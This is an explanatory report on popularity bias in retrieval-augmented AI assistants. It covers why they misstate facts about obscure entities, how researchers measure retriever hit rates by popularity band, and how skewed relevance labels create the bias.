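# Correcting popularity bias in retrieval so that AI assistants stay truthful about obscure facts

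## Why do assistants that look things up still get obscure facts wrong?

AI assistants that look things up usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents for a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Google's AI summaries and chatbots with web search both work roughly this way. Looking things up generally makes answers more accurate, but assistants still make mistakes, more often about obscure entities, meaning people, places, works and things that few documents cover. One suspected cause is popularity bias, a system's tendency to favour popular items or entities more than their relevance to the query justifies. Researchers have studied this bias for years in recommender systems, the software that picks films, songs or products for a user, and have developed several corrections. It is much less clear whether those corrections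 would also keep an assistant truthful about obscure facts.

*AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (The Canadian Press, 2025) reports that the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a December concert by MacIsaac, a well-known fiddler, because a Google AI summary falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. MacIsaac says the material came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. He has since sued Google for at least $1.5 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*. Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce a False AI Answer* (2026) describes a similar German case, in which the Regional Court of Aachen ordered Google in September 2026 to stop spreading an AI answer that described a local doctor using true facts about a different man.

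MacIsaac has won three Juno awards, so there are plenty of accurate pages about him, yet the system still confused him with someone else. When only one or two pages about a person exist, the system has far less accurate text to weigh against an unrelated article.

### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "How long is the Colorado River in Argentina?" *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that English Wikipedia had eight Colorado Rivers in September 2025. The one in the American Southwest is by far the best known.

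The system's builders split a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia or a crawl of the web, into passages and index them in advance. When a user asks a question, the retriever scores the passages against it and returns the few with the highest scores. Most retrievers use one of two kinds of score, or a blend of both.

BM25 is a keyword formula. For a question q and a passage d it adds up, over every word w in the question,

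idf(w) × f(w, d) × (k₁ + 1) / (f(w, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length(d) / average length))

Here f(w, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, idf(w) is a weight that is higher for words found in fewer passages, and k₁ and b are constants that the builders set. With this formula, "Argentina" counts for more than "river", each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a long passage gains nothing from its length alone. BM25 needs no training, but it matches words rather than meanings, so "how long" does not match a passage that gives the river's "length".

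A dense retriever avoids this problem by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings, such as "how long" and "length", lie close together. A neural network computes an embedding for each passage in advance and for the question when it arrives, and the retriever ranks passages by how close their embeddings are to the question's. Dense retrievers are weak at matching names because the network has learned from examples dominated by common names and words. *RPDR*, a 2026 proposal for training such retrievers on rare entities, found that when rare names share the word "John" and differ only in a small detail, dense retrievers mostly match on "John".

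Either way, the retriever passes on only the k highest-ranked passages (the top k), where k is often ten or fewer. The generator, the language model that writes the answer, works from these passages, so a passage ranked k + 1 or lower has no effect on the answer.

### Missed, mistaken or ignored

Suppose the retriever returns passages on Argentine geography, none of which gives the river's length. The right page is in the collection but outside the top k results. The generator can then decline to answer or fall back on its "parametric" memory, which is whatever its parameters retain from training.

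A namesake's page is more dangerous because nothing about it signals a failed search. A passage about the American Colorado River contains a length, in the expected form and under the expected name. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) tested retrievers on questions with enough detail to tell namesakes apart, and found them about twice as likely to fetch wrong documents for the less popular bearers of a name as for the most popular one. If pages about both rivers reach the generator, it may blend them into what *AmbigDocs* (2024) calls a "merged answer", which lists several answers without saying which entity each belongs to. Shared names are also more common among more obscure entities. Braslavski and colleagues counted 3,293 non-unique names among about 41,000 rivers with English Wikipedia pages.

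An assistant can also retrieve the right page and still answer wrongly, because the generator misreads the passage or writes what it remembers instead. This is probably less of a problem for obscure subjects than for famous ones. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models rely on memory for well-known facts and on retrieved text when their internal confidence is low. Relying on retrieved text also makes a wrong page more harmful. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) took questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly from memory and then added documents. The model moved away from its correct answer in 56.8% of cases when all the documents were misleading, and in 37.8% even when they were clean.

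Few studies count how often each failure occurs. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) sorted 1,200 failures of a system that answers questions about images. In 12.1% of them, the retriever missed a page that was in the collection, and in 8.2% it found the right page but the generator answered incorrectly. In 26.0%, the collection had nothing on the entity, which better ranking cannot fix. The system answered 74.3% of questions correctly when the entity's Wikipedia page had more than 10,000 views a month, and 41.2% when it had fewer than 100. The paper attributes this gap to the collection because a second system has a similar gap. That inference is weak, since two retrievers with the same bias would produce the same pattern.

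### Accuracy follows popularity

Two groups independently established the link between popularity and accuracy in 2022. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents in models' training data that mention both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of such documents rose from ten to 10,000. Human annotators did best on the rare questions, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. The group also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and trained a new model without them. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had had many documents and hardly at all on those that had had few, which suggests that the documents cause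 the accuracy.

The next experiment by Kandpal and colleagues is the best reason to look at the retriever. When they gave models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, the models were somewhat more accurate on rare facts than on common ones. When BM25 chose three paragraphs instead, the models still improved at every level of rarity, and most on rare facts, although BM25 was slightly less likely to find the answer when the fact was rare.

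In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, by putting facts from Wikidata, a public database, into templates such as "Who was the director of...?" They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 got 19% right from memory and a far smaller model, with 20 billion parameters, got 16%, so size hardly helped. Retrieval helped enough that a model with only 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on these questions after reading a single paragraph from Contriever, a dense retriever.

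Retrieval helped little on popular subjects, and sometimes did harm. Across PopQA, it turned 17% of GPT-3's answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped, but in only 14% of those where it hurt. Mallen and colleagues therefore switched retrieval off for subjects above a popularity threshold, which raised accuracy to 46.5%, 5.3 points better than any fixed policy. Li, Yan and colleagues later built a detector for rare knowledge on the same principle and more than quadrupled average speed (*On the Role of Long-tail Knowledge in Retrieval Augmented Large Language Models*, 2024). These methods reduce the harm from bad retrieval on popular subjects, but answers about obscure ones still depend on what the retriever finds. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) argues that retrieval alone cannot close the gap, because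 retrievers are themselves weak on rare entities.

Today's models remember far more than GPT-3 did but are still less accurate about rare facts. The main reason now appears to be that they have trouble recalling facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models without search on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original text leading up to the fact and had it supply the rest. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four differently worded questions, two of them in reverse. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. When it answered at once, it could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% from the most-viewed. Reasoning before answering narrowed that gap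 from 21.3 to 12.5 points. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) is consistent with this. The three strongest of the 32 models it tested almost always recalled at least one verified answer to a question about a rare fact, but gave complete answers only about half the time.

When asked about something obscure, a frontier model often has the fact stored but fails to produce it. Smaller models do worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers that versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B gave with near certainty, and checked where the correct word ranked among the models' candidates. Its median rank was 5 or 6 for common facts and between 16 and 42 for obscure ones.

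The problem also appears in longer answers, which are closer to ordinary use. Braslavski and colleagues had GPT-5 describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, again without search, and used an automatic checker to compare each statement with Wikipedia. Depending on the category, Wikipedia supported 74–88% of statements about the most popular entities and 50–63% of those about the rarest. GPT-5 made almost as many statements about a rare river (about 27) as about a famous one (about 30). Some of the unsupported statements may be true, since Wikipedia pages on rare entities contain little information. When the checker could also use other Wikipedia pages, the gap between popular and rare rivers shrank from 24 percentage points to 13.

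*Beyond Questions* (2026), however, found that the share of GPT-5.4's statements that were correct fell from 69% for the least popular entities to 62% for the most popular. The model also produced a smaller share of the known facts about the least popular entities, 34% against 47%. It may make fewer statements about entities it has less information about. DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy, by contrast, rose with popularity.

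There is less public evidence about assistants that do search. Oumi, an AI startup, ran 4,326 short factual questions through Google at the request of the New York Times and had GPT-5 grade the AI summaries. According to the Miami Herald, which carried the Times report, 85% were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Over the same months, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder, which also quotes Google's objection that the study has "serious holes". These totals combine famous and obscure subjects, so they don't show how much of February's 9% error rate is due to obscurity.

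### How much a better retriever could gain

A confident error is a wrong answer given as fact, where the assistant could have said that it did not know. Simple bookkeeping connects such errors to the retriever:

confident errors = (1 − h) × a_miss × w_miss + h × a_hit × w_hit

A question is a hit if a document containing its answer is in the top k results, and a miss otherwise. The hit rate h is the share of questions that are hits, a is the share of questions that the assistant answers, and w is the share of those answers that are wrong. Both a and w differ between misses and hits. If the retriever fails to return the right page, or returns a namesake's instead, any wrong answer that results adds to the left-hand term, which covers misses. If the retriever returns the right page but the generator doesn't use it, a wrong answer adds to the right-hand term, which covers hits.

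Suppose that after a miss the assistant still answers 80% of the time and that 90% of those answers are wrong, while after a hit it always answers and is wrong 5% of the time. With a hit rate of 0.5,

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.385

and with a hit rate of 0.7,

0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.251

Confident errors fall from 38.5% to 25.1% of all questions. Nearly all the errors come from misses, so each extra percentage point of hit rate removes about two-thirds of a percentage point of error.

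These inputs are invented, but results on PopQA give comparable ones. Mallen and colleagues' breakdown for GPT-3 with Contriever implies a hit rate of 0.42, with about 90% of answers wrong after a miss and 16% after a hit. If every reply counts as an answer, the overall error rate is 59%. Raising the hit rate to 0.62 would lower it to about 44%.

That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the generator can use the newly found pages as easily as those the retriever already found. Questions that are hard for the retriever may well be harder for the generator too. The test for whether a page contains the answer is also lenient, since a page about a namesake can include the right word by chance. And a change that raises the hit rate for obscure subjects may lower it for famous ones, so the estimate needs to be calculated separately for each group. Abstention, which means declining to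 answer for lack of knowledge or evidence, can also help by lowering a_miss directly, without any change to the retriever.

### What recommender research offers

Getting obscure pages into the top k more often means increasing their exposure, which is how often and how prominently a ranking shows an item to its reader. On a film site, the reader is a person, and exposure reinforces itself. Suppose two films would each please one viewer in ten. If the site shows the first 900 times and the second 100 times, it collects 90 clicks on the first and 10 on the second. A model that learns from raw clicks will rate the first film higher and show it even more, which brings it more clicks, although viewers like the two films equally.

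In RAG, the search results go to a language model, which doesn't click on anything, so the feedback loop is less direct. It can still run through people, who label or click on pages that an earlier search showed them, and those records train the next retriever.

Recommender research has three main kinds of correction. Inverse propensity weighting weights each observed training example by one over its propensity (the probability that the item was shown, labelled or otherwise observed), so that under-observed kinds of items are not underrepresented in training. Calibrated ranking adjusts the output, making either the scores match true probabilities of relevance or the mix of items in a list match a target. Exposure fairness requires items of similar merit to receive similar exposure over many rankings.

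These corrections all come from recommendation, which is a more forgiving task. A recommender has many acceptable items to choose from, so a viewer who gets a good obscure film instead of a good famous one loses nothing. A factual question often has only one right page, so replacing a famous page with an obscure one helps only if the obscure page is the correct one. Alternating between the pages of two Colorado Rivers would give them equal exposure, but it would put the wrong page first half the time.

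Popularity can also be useful evidence of which entity a question means. Someone who asks only "How long is the Colorado River?" most likely means the American one, and *AmbigDocs* acknowledges that answering for the likelier entity can be more useful than declining. A correction that ignored popularity would get that question wrong. The correction needs to apply when the question rules out the famous river, as it does by naming Argentina.

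## How is popularity bias in retrieval measured, and how large is it?

*RPDR* reports the newest published hit rates by popularity. Four standard dense retrievers found the answer in their top ten passages for 52–55% of PopQA questions about obscure entities and 80–90% of those about famous ones. BM25 did better than the dense retrievers on the obscure entities. The size of the measured gap depends on how researchers define "obscure" and on what else differs between the two groups of questions.

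### The procedure

Researchers choose a measure of popularity and collect questions that each concern one entity. They sort the questions into bands by the entity's popularity, run the retriever, and compare hit rates across the bands.

A retriever may have a lower hit rate for obscure entities because the questions about them are harder, rather than because it is biased. Running BM25 on the same questions helps to check this, since BM25 isn't trained and so can't have learned to favour famous names. Researchers also need to compare questions of the same type, such as birthplaces with birthplaces. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* that DPR, a dense retriever widely used at the time, succeeded on 77.3% of questions about capitals but only 25.4% of questions about where someone was born. If the famous entities were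 mostly countries and the obscure ones mostly people, even a retriever with no popularity bias would show a large gap.

The collection also has to contain the answers. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested retrievers on 500 PopQA questions about obscure entities, using a collection of 500,000 passages, and every retriever had a hit rate of 0%. The collection was too small to cover those entities. Researchers usually split English Wikipedia into 21 million passages.

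Studies can compare documents instead of questions. In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) paired Wikipedia paragraphs that had similar features affecting how easy they are to find, but differed in how strongly a retriever's training had marked them as likely to be relevant. A language model then wrote questions for both. Dense retrievers found the favoured paragraphs much more easily, and the difference was considerably smaller for BM25. Matching paragraphs this way rules out more alternative explanations than comparing popularity bands does.

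It is also possible to skip popularity altogether and measure how evenly a retriever spreads exposure over a collection. Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025), in *T-Retrievability*, gave each document D the score

r(D) = (1 / number of questions) × Σ 1 / log(1 + rank of D)

where the sum runs over about 100,000 real questions from Bing's search log. They then computed the Gini coefficient of these scores, which is 0 when every document has the same score and approaches 1 when a few documents have nearly all of it. BM25 had a coefficient of 0.47, and SPLADE, a retriever that learns its own word weights, had 0.39, the most even of five systems.

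Some documents answer more questions than others, so uneven exposure alone does not show bias. When Chang and colleagues computed the coefficient within each of 5,000 groups of similar questions and averaged the results, SPLADE went from the most even system to the least even. The coefficient also doesn't measure whether the documents that gained exposure were the right ones, so hit rates by band are more useful for judging whether an assistant will answer correctly.

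### What counts as popular

PopQA uses Wikipedia page views, which are public and easy to obtain. But page views measure how many people look for an entity, not how much has been written about it, and they spike when the entity is in the news. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* used views from a single month, October 2019, and acknowledged that they fluctuate. To limit the noise, it dropped every shared name whose most popular entity led the next by less than 10%.

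Incoming links from other Wikipedia pages are more stable and more closely reflect how well documented an entity is, but they also partly depend on how editors lay out pages. For example, a village can collect hundreds of links from a navigation box that appears on every page about its district, even if little has been written about the village.

The number of training documents that mention an entity is the measure closest to the suspected cause of popularity bias, since a model can learn only from its training text. Few developers publish their training data, and counting takes a lot of computation even when they do. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions in the 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) used to train OLMo, an open family of models. Indexing the text took 16 machines seven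 days. Counts of names also include other things with the same name, so they used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases such as "us" for the United States. A retriever also learns from labelled pairs of questions and passages, so even an exact count of mentions in general text covers only part of its training data.

These measures often disagree, especially about obscure entities. Mozafari and colleagues compared page views with training counts using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank entities in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across 2,000 entities of five types, the average correlation was 0.755. Among the rarest 200 of each type it was 0.101, and for people 0.003. The 0.755 is probably too high, because the sample included only the most and least common entities. The 0.101 is low partly because any correlation shrinks within a narrow range, though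 among the most common 200 it was still 0.408. Page views can therefore separate famous entities from obscure ones, but they are a poor guide to which of two obscure entities has more written about it, so dividing obscure entities into narrow bands by page views may mean very little.

*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found even weaker agreement among three measures of popularity: page views, the frequency of names in 200,000 Wikipedia articles, and the number of links to each entity in a graph of facts. The correlations between them ranged from 0.24 to 0.35.

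The choice of measure can change a result severalfold. *Think Before You Link* (2026), a study of matching names in text to the right entity, used 15 definitions of "rare". Its best system beat a baseline by 6.9 percentage points on the whole test, and by 5.5 to 23.3 points on rare entities, depending on the definition. A researcher who tried several definitions and reported only one could make a correction look far better than it is.

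These bands sort questions by their subject, but the answer can be familiar or unfamiliar too. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, wrote pairs of sentences that were identical except for the answer. They also measured how much more probable the language model inside each retriever rated one answer than the other before it was given either sentence. In all eight retrievers tested, the more probable the model rated an answer, the more the retriever favoured the sentence containing it. The correlation was 0.21 for DPR and 0.52 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a much newer model. The tendency persisted when the sentence containing the more probable answer was about something other than what the question asked. So of two equally obscure people, one born in Paris may be easier to find than one born in a village, and bands based on the subject would miss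 the difference. The sentences came from templates and the answers were single tokens, so the effect in ordinary documents may be larger or smaller.

### The gap in 2021

Much later work builds on EntityQuestions, a test that Sciavolino and colleagues published in 2021. By then, dense retrievers had overtaken BM25 on standard tests. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the dense retriever DPR found the answer in its top 20 passages 80.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for BM25. EntityQuestions has simpler questions, made by filling 24 templates, such as "Where was [name] born?", with up to 1,000 Wikidata facts each. On these, DPR found the answer in its top 20 passages 49.7% of the time and BM25 72.0%.

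To test whether popularity explained the reversal, the researchers sorted the facts within each question type by the number of Wikipedia links to their subject, then divided them into eight bands with roughly equal total numbers of links. The lowest band therefore contained far more entities than the highest. DPR did well on the most popular entities but quickly got worse on rarer ones, while BM25 varied much less. DPR also did better on entities that had appeared in its training questions than on randomly chosen ones.

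The 22-point deficit against BM25 reflects more than popularity bias. Further training DPR on birthplace questions about other people, whose names and birthplaces had no words in common with the test, raised its hit rate on birthplaces from 25.4% to 73.9%, close to BM25's 75.3%. Much of the deficit on that question type therefore came from how rarely such questions appeared in DPR's earlier training. The decline across bands is better evidence of popularity bias, because the question type stays the same.

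The AmbER sets, published the same year in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, test a harder case, in which famous and obscure entities share a name. One set covers Abe Lincoln the president and Abe Lincoln the trombonist. A retriever that always returns the president's page will do well on "Which battle did Abe Lincoln fight in?" without telling the two apart, so each set also asks about the less popular entity, as in "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" There are 2,093 sets about people and 5,237 about other things, such as films, songs and companies.

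When several entities shared a name, all four retrievers in the study did worse on the less popular ones. For questions about things other than people, DPR ranked the right page first 49.2% of the time for the most popular entity with a given name and 22.2% for the others. TF-IDF, an older relative of BM25, scored 21.7% and 5.4%. Keyword matching is therefore not an unbiased baseline when names are shared, perhaps because popular entities have longer pages on which the name occurs more often. Seven people who tried about 120 of the questions chose the right page out of three almost every time, so the questions contain enough information to identify the right entity.

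Retrievers ranked a namesake's page above the right one about 2 to 10 times as often when the question was about the less popular entity, depending on the retriever and task. This gap was often larger than the twofold difference given in the paper's summary. For DPR on questions about people, the rate was 2.6% for the more popular namesakes and 27.0% for the less popular ones. These mix-ups are the errors most like the one Ashley MacIsaac describes.

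Sharing a name makes a document harder to find even when popularity plays no part. Ning, Li and Kong (*"PRISM" Is Not All You Need*, 2026) compared 1,400 scientific papers whose short names belong to other papers too with 1,400 papers that have unique names, matched by year, field and title length. Each query consisted of the name and three terms from the paper's abstract. BM25, searching titles, ranked the right paper first for 59.4% of the shared names and 85.1% of the unique ones, a gap of 25.7 points. A small dense retriever had a gap of 13.2 points. The gap was 6.9 points when E5, another dense retriever, searched abstracts as well as titles. Obscure entities share names more often, so a test that ignores shared names may mistake the effects of ambiguity for popularity bias.

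### Has the gap narrowed?

Dense retrievers have largely caught up with BM25 on simple questions about entities. *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (Yamada, Ri and colleagues, 2025) reports top-20 hit rates on EntityQuestions of 70.8–72.4% for three off-the-shelf embedding models, compared with 71.2% for BM25 and 56.8% for its own version of DPR. But *RPDR*'s results by band suggest that the average rose without much change for the most obscure entities. The table gives *RPDR*'s top-10 hit rates on PopQA, in per cent. The obscure band covers entities with a frequency of 10 to 100, and the famous band covers those above 10,000.

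| Retriever | Obscure | Middle | Famous | Famous minus obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6 | 46.2 | 53.8 | −8.8 |
| Contriever | 52.3 | 53.3 | 80.0 | 27.7 |
| BGE | 53.9 | 57.4 | 82.4 | 28.5 |
| NV-Embed | 55.0 | 63.5 | 89.9 | 34.9 |
| Gemma | 53.8 | 66.9 | 88.7 | 34.9 |

Contriever dates from 2021 and the three models below it from 2024. NV-Embed, which uses a much larger language model, gained 9.9 points over Contriever on famous entities and 2.7 on obscure ones, so the gap between them grew from 28 points to 35. The gap also grew on EntityQuestions, from 14 points to 23. On obscure entities, NV-Embed roughly matched BM25 on EntityQuestions (48.4% against 48.3%) but was still 7.6 points behind it on PopQA.

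BM25 has a higher hit rate on obscure entities in PopQA, so those questions are probably not just harder to search for. BM25 gives extra weight to rare words, including rare names. But the popularity bands mix question types, and a hit means only that the words of the answer appear in a passage, so the 35 points are a rough estimate of the bias.

Nobody appears to have published hit rates by popularity band for the general-purpose embedding models released in 2025 and 2026. These models may have closed the gap, but the trend up to 2024 gives no reason to assume so. *With Argus Eyes* estimates the risk of a failed search for each entity, which could eventually show the bias in more detail than popularity bands do.

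### From retrieval to answers

Results on the AmbER sets show how a gap in retrieval leads to a gap in accuracy. On questions about non-human entities, a question-answering model given the right page scored 85.1 for the most popular entity with a given name and 81.8 for the others with that name. When the model was given 20 pages retrieved by DPR instead, it scored 31.3 and 20.4.

Even so, retrieval can narrow the accuracy gap between popular and obscure subjects. On *ADAM* (2025), a test of biographical knowledge, GPT-4 without retrieval got about 65% right for the least popular people and more than 90% for the most popular. Retrieval reduced the differences between popularity groups but did not eliminate them.

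*Who Benefits from RAG?* (Dehghan and McDonald, 2026) reports that retrieval more often widens the differences. The study used Wikipedia articles from the Fair Ranking Track of TREC 2022, a yearly evaluation of search systems. The articles are labelled for popularity (low, medium-low, medium-high and high) and three other attributes. The study covered cities, geography and military history, with 144 to 245 queries per topic. The systems wrote either an article for a given title or a title for a given article, rather than answering questions. BM25, SPLADE or Contriever retrieved ten documents, and Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B wrote the text.

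For each attribute, Dehghan and McDonald averaged the scores within each of the four groups and took the range, the highest average minus the lowest. Retrieval raised average scores overall, but in most comparisons it also widened the range. In article writing, popularity produced the widest ranges of any attribute, reaching 20.8 points for geography.

The results for popularity are more mixed than that summary suggests. These are the ranges between popularity groups for geography, in points, with the span across the three retrievers in the last column:

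| Task | Generator | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing articles | Llama | 5.7 | 14.7–14.9 |
| Writing articles | Gemma | 8.3 | 16.8–20.8 |
| Writing titles | Llama | 7.0 | 2.0–3.0 |
| Writing titles | Gemma | 24.8 | 9.6–13.9 |

With the same topic, generators and retrievers, the range roughly doubled or more in article writing but fell by almost half or more in title writing. The effect of retrieval on the differences between popular and unpopular subjects evidently depends on the task.

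A range also doesn't show which group gained. In title writing with Gemma and BM25, the popularity groups' gains from retrieval differed by as much as 36.7 points. The range across groups was 24.8 points before retrieval and 13.9 after, so a group that had been at least 22.8 points behind another must have ended up at least 11.9 points ahead of it. This could mean that obscure places overtook famous ones, or the reverse. With only about 36 geography queries per group, chance alone would also produce a range well above zero.

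The scoring is a bigger obstacle to conclusions about truthfulness. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing for gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. If the reference says "The town lies in northern Chile," the wrong answer "The town lies in northern Peru" matches five of six words and scores 83 out of 100, while the correct answer "It is a Chilean settlement in the north" scores 14. The prompt for titles also presented the retrieved documents as a pattern to follow, so some of the improvement may come from imitating Wikipedia's style better. Dehghan and McDonald show that retrieval can affect popularity groups very differently, but not that it makes answers about obscure subjects more or less true.

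### What a convincing test of a correction needs

Researchers should test any correction on popularity bands within each question type, using at least two measures of popularity, because a gain under one definition of "rare" may disappear under another. For every question, the collection must contain a page with the answer. Each band also needs enough questions, since detecting a fall in confident errors from 30% to 25% takes roughly 1,250 questions per retriever at the usual statistical thresholds, or fewer if both retrievers are tested on the same questions.

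The test also needs a set of shared names, like the AmbER sets, with questions about both the famous and the obscure entities that share each name. A retriever that learned to favour obscure pages regardless of the question would improve on questions about the obscure entities and get worse on questions about the famous ones. Matched questions about unique names, as in Ning and colleagues' comparison, would separate the effect of ambiguity from that of popularity.

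A comparison of retrievers has to keep the generator, its instructions, the collection and the number of passages the same, because any of them can alter the gap. Dehghan and McDonald found that Gemma usually produced wider ranges than Llama with the same retriever. If a study introduced a better retriever and a newer generator together, it would be impossible to tell which had helped.

Finally, the test has to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately in every band. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared three commercial RAG systems. All three were 97.0–98.0% accurate when they answered, but Gemini declined 0.2% of the questions, OpenAI's system 3.3% and CustomGPT.ai's 11.1%. These figures imply that Gemini gave both the most right answers (about 96.8% of all questions, against 94.8% for OpenAI's system) and the most wrong answers (about 3.0%, against 1.9%).

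## Why do retrievers favour well-known subjects?

A retriever can favour well-known subjects for at least three reasons. The people who label its training data may mostly pick mainstream pages. Pages on popular subjects may crowd out an obscure page with similar content. And a few pages may have embeddings that lie close to those of almost any question. BM25 learns nothing from labels and uses no embeddings, so its good results on obscure entities don't show which of these reasons matters most.

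### Labels cover mainstream pages

A dense retriever usually learns from questions paired with passages that someone has marked as relevant. Training moves each question's embedding towards that of its marked passage and away from those of other passages. Annotators can't read millions of passages for every question, so they judge only a few, and training generally treats the unjudged ones as irrelevant.

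If the marked passages have something in common, such as being long overviews, the retriever can reduce its training error by scoring all long overviews higher, whatever the question. Valentini and colleagues call such a preference a relevance prior. They write it P(R | d), the probability that annotators would mark document d as relevant (R), judging by the document alone. Bayes' rule shows how the prior affects a ranking:

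P(R | q, d) = P(R | d) × P(q | R, d) / P(q | d)

The fraction on the right grows as question q fits the document better. Suppose an obscure page fits a question 1.5 times as well as a famous page does, but annotators mark pages like it as relevant half as often. Its estimated relevance is then 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times the famous page's, so the famous page ranks first. A prior can also be useful, since badly formatted sales pages, for example, seldom answer questions.

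To test whether labels can create such a preference, Valentini and colleagues built an artificial one into training data. They took 1,000 questions, each with one relevant answer, from LoTTE, a dataset based on Stack Exchange answers, and added about 200,000 unjudged answers of similar topic and length. They put the meaningless tag "[X]" at the start of a share M of the relevant answers and a share 1 − M of the unjudged ones, then trained two small retrievers. In the test, half of the relevant answers had the tag, so it no longer carried any information. The retrievers trained with M at 0.9 or 1.0 were worse at finding relevant answers that lacked the tag, and this effect grew with M. Those trained with M at 0.5 showed no such effect, and neither did BM25. Only the tag placement differed between the training runs, so the skewed labels must have caused the bias.

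The measure of trouble was findability, which averages a document's ranking over the questions it is relevant to:

F(d) = (1 / number of questions d is relevant to) × Σ s

where s is 1 / rank if the document is in the top 100 and 0 otherwise. A page that ranks first for one such question and fourth for another has a findability of (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625. Findability leaves out questions that the document doesn't answer, so it doesn't penalise a page for being useful to few people.

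Real training data has no planted tag, so the researchers had to estimate the prior. They took the embeddings that BGE, one of the retrievers in *RPDR*'s comparison, gives to about 2.3 million passages marked relevant in its training data and 13 million that served as wrong answers. Without changing the embeddings, they fitted a simple classifier to them:

estimated P(R | d) = σ(w · φ(d) + b)

Here φ(d) is the passage's embedding, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. The classifier is not given a question, so if it can separate relevant from unjudged passages in data it wasn't fitted to, the embeddings must record some general difference between them.

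How well the classifier separated relevant passages from unjudged ones depended on the dataset. Valentini and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random relevant passage above a random unjudged one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was about 0.93 on FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia), 0.84 on MIRACL (questions about Wikipedia) and 0.76 on Natural Questions. It was only 0.55 on LoTTE and close to chance on two collections of scientific and medical papers.

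These differences fit how the datasets were built. FEVER's claims come from heavily visited Wikipedia pages. When the researchers showed a language model 500 pairs of FEVER passages, it described the unjudged ones as short stubs on niche subjects and the relevant ones as thorough summaries of mainstream topics. A second model, using that description, classified 81% of new passages correctly. On MIRACL and Natural Questions, the main difference was that relevant passages were self-contained opening paragraphs, while unjudged ones came from further down the article and lacked context.

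A relevance prior overlaps with popularity bias but is not the same. It puts a three-line article about an obscure village at a disadvantage, but it does the same to a detail in the fortieth paragraph of a president's biography, even though the president is well known.

On most datasets, BGE and two other dense retrievers, NV-Embed and GTE, found documents more easily when their estimated prior was higher. BM25 showed no consistent pattern. The three dense retrievers also gave the same documents similar priors (correlations of 0.49 to 0.69), probably because they share much of their training data. Combining two of them is therefore unlikely to cancel the bias.

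The best evidence on real documents is the matched comparison of Wikipedia paragraphs, in which BM25's gap was much smaller than the dense retrievers'. Valentini and colleagues sampled 1,000 paragraphs from the top tenth by estimated prior and matched each with one from the bottom tenth on ten features, including length, name density, word rarity and position in the article. For example, they matched the opening of the article on the National Railway Museum in York with the opening of one on a historic commercial building in New Providence, Iowa, both with just over 100 content words.

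A language model wrote four questions for each paragraph, following instructions to summarise it and then generalise. One question for the Iowa building asks how communities rebuild commercial areas after disasters, which dozens of other pages might answer equally well. The comparison is therefore better evidence about exploratory searches than about questions that name an obscure entity. It may exaggerate the effect if generalised questions match niche pages less closely than mainstream ones, though BM25's smaller gap limits how much of the difference this could explain.

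Valentini and colleagues note that separable embeddings are necessary for a learned prior but not sufficient, because the language model underneath the retriever might already have separated the passages before retrieval training. They checked this with Mistral-7B, the model from which BGE was made. The classifier's AUC was higher with BGE's embeddings than with Mistral-7B's on eight of ten datasets, clearly so on five, and the gains were largest where the prior was strongest. Further training thus seems to strengthen a difference that already partly exists. That training included clustering and classification tasks as well as retrieval, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of relevance labels. The researchers also didn't test whether the prior leads to worse answers in RAG.

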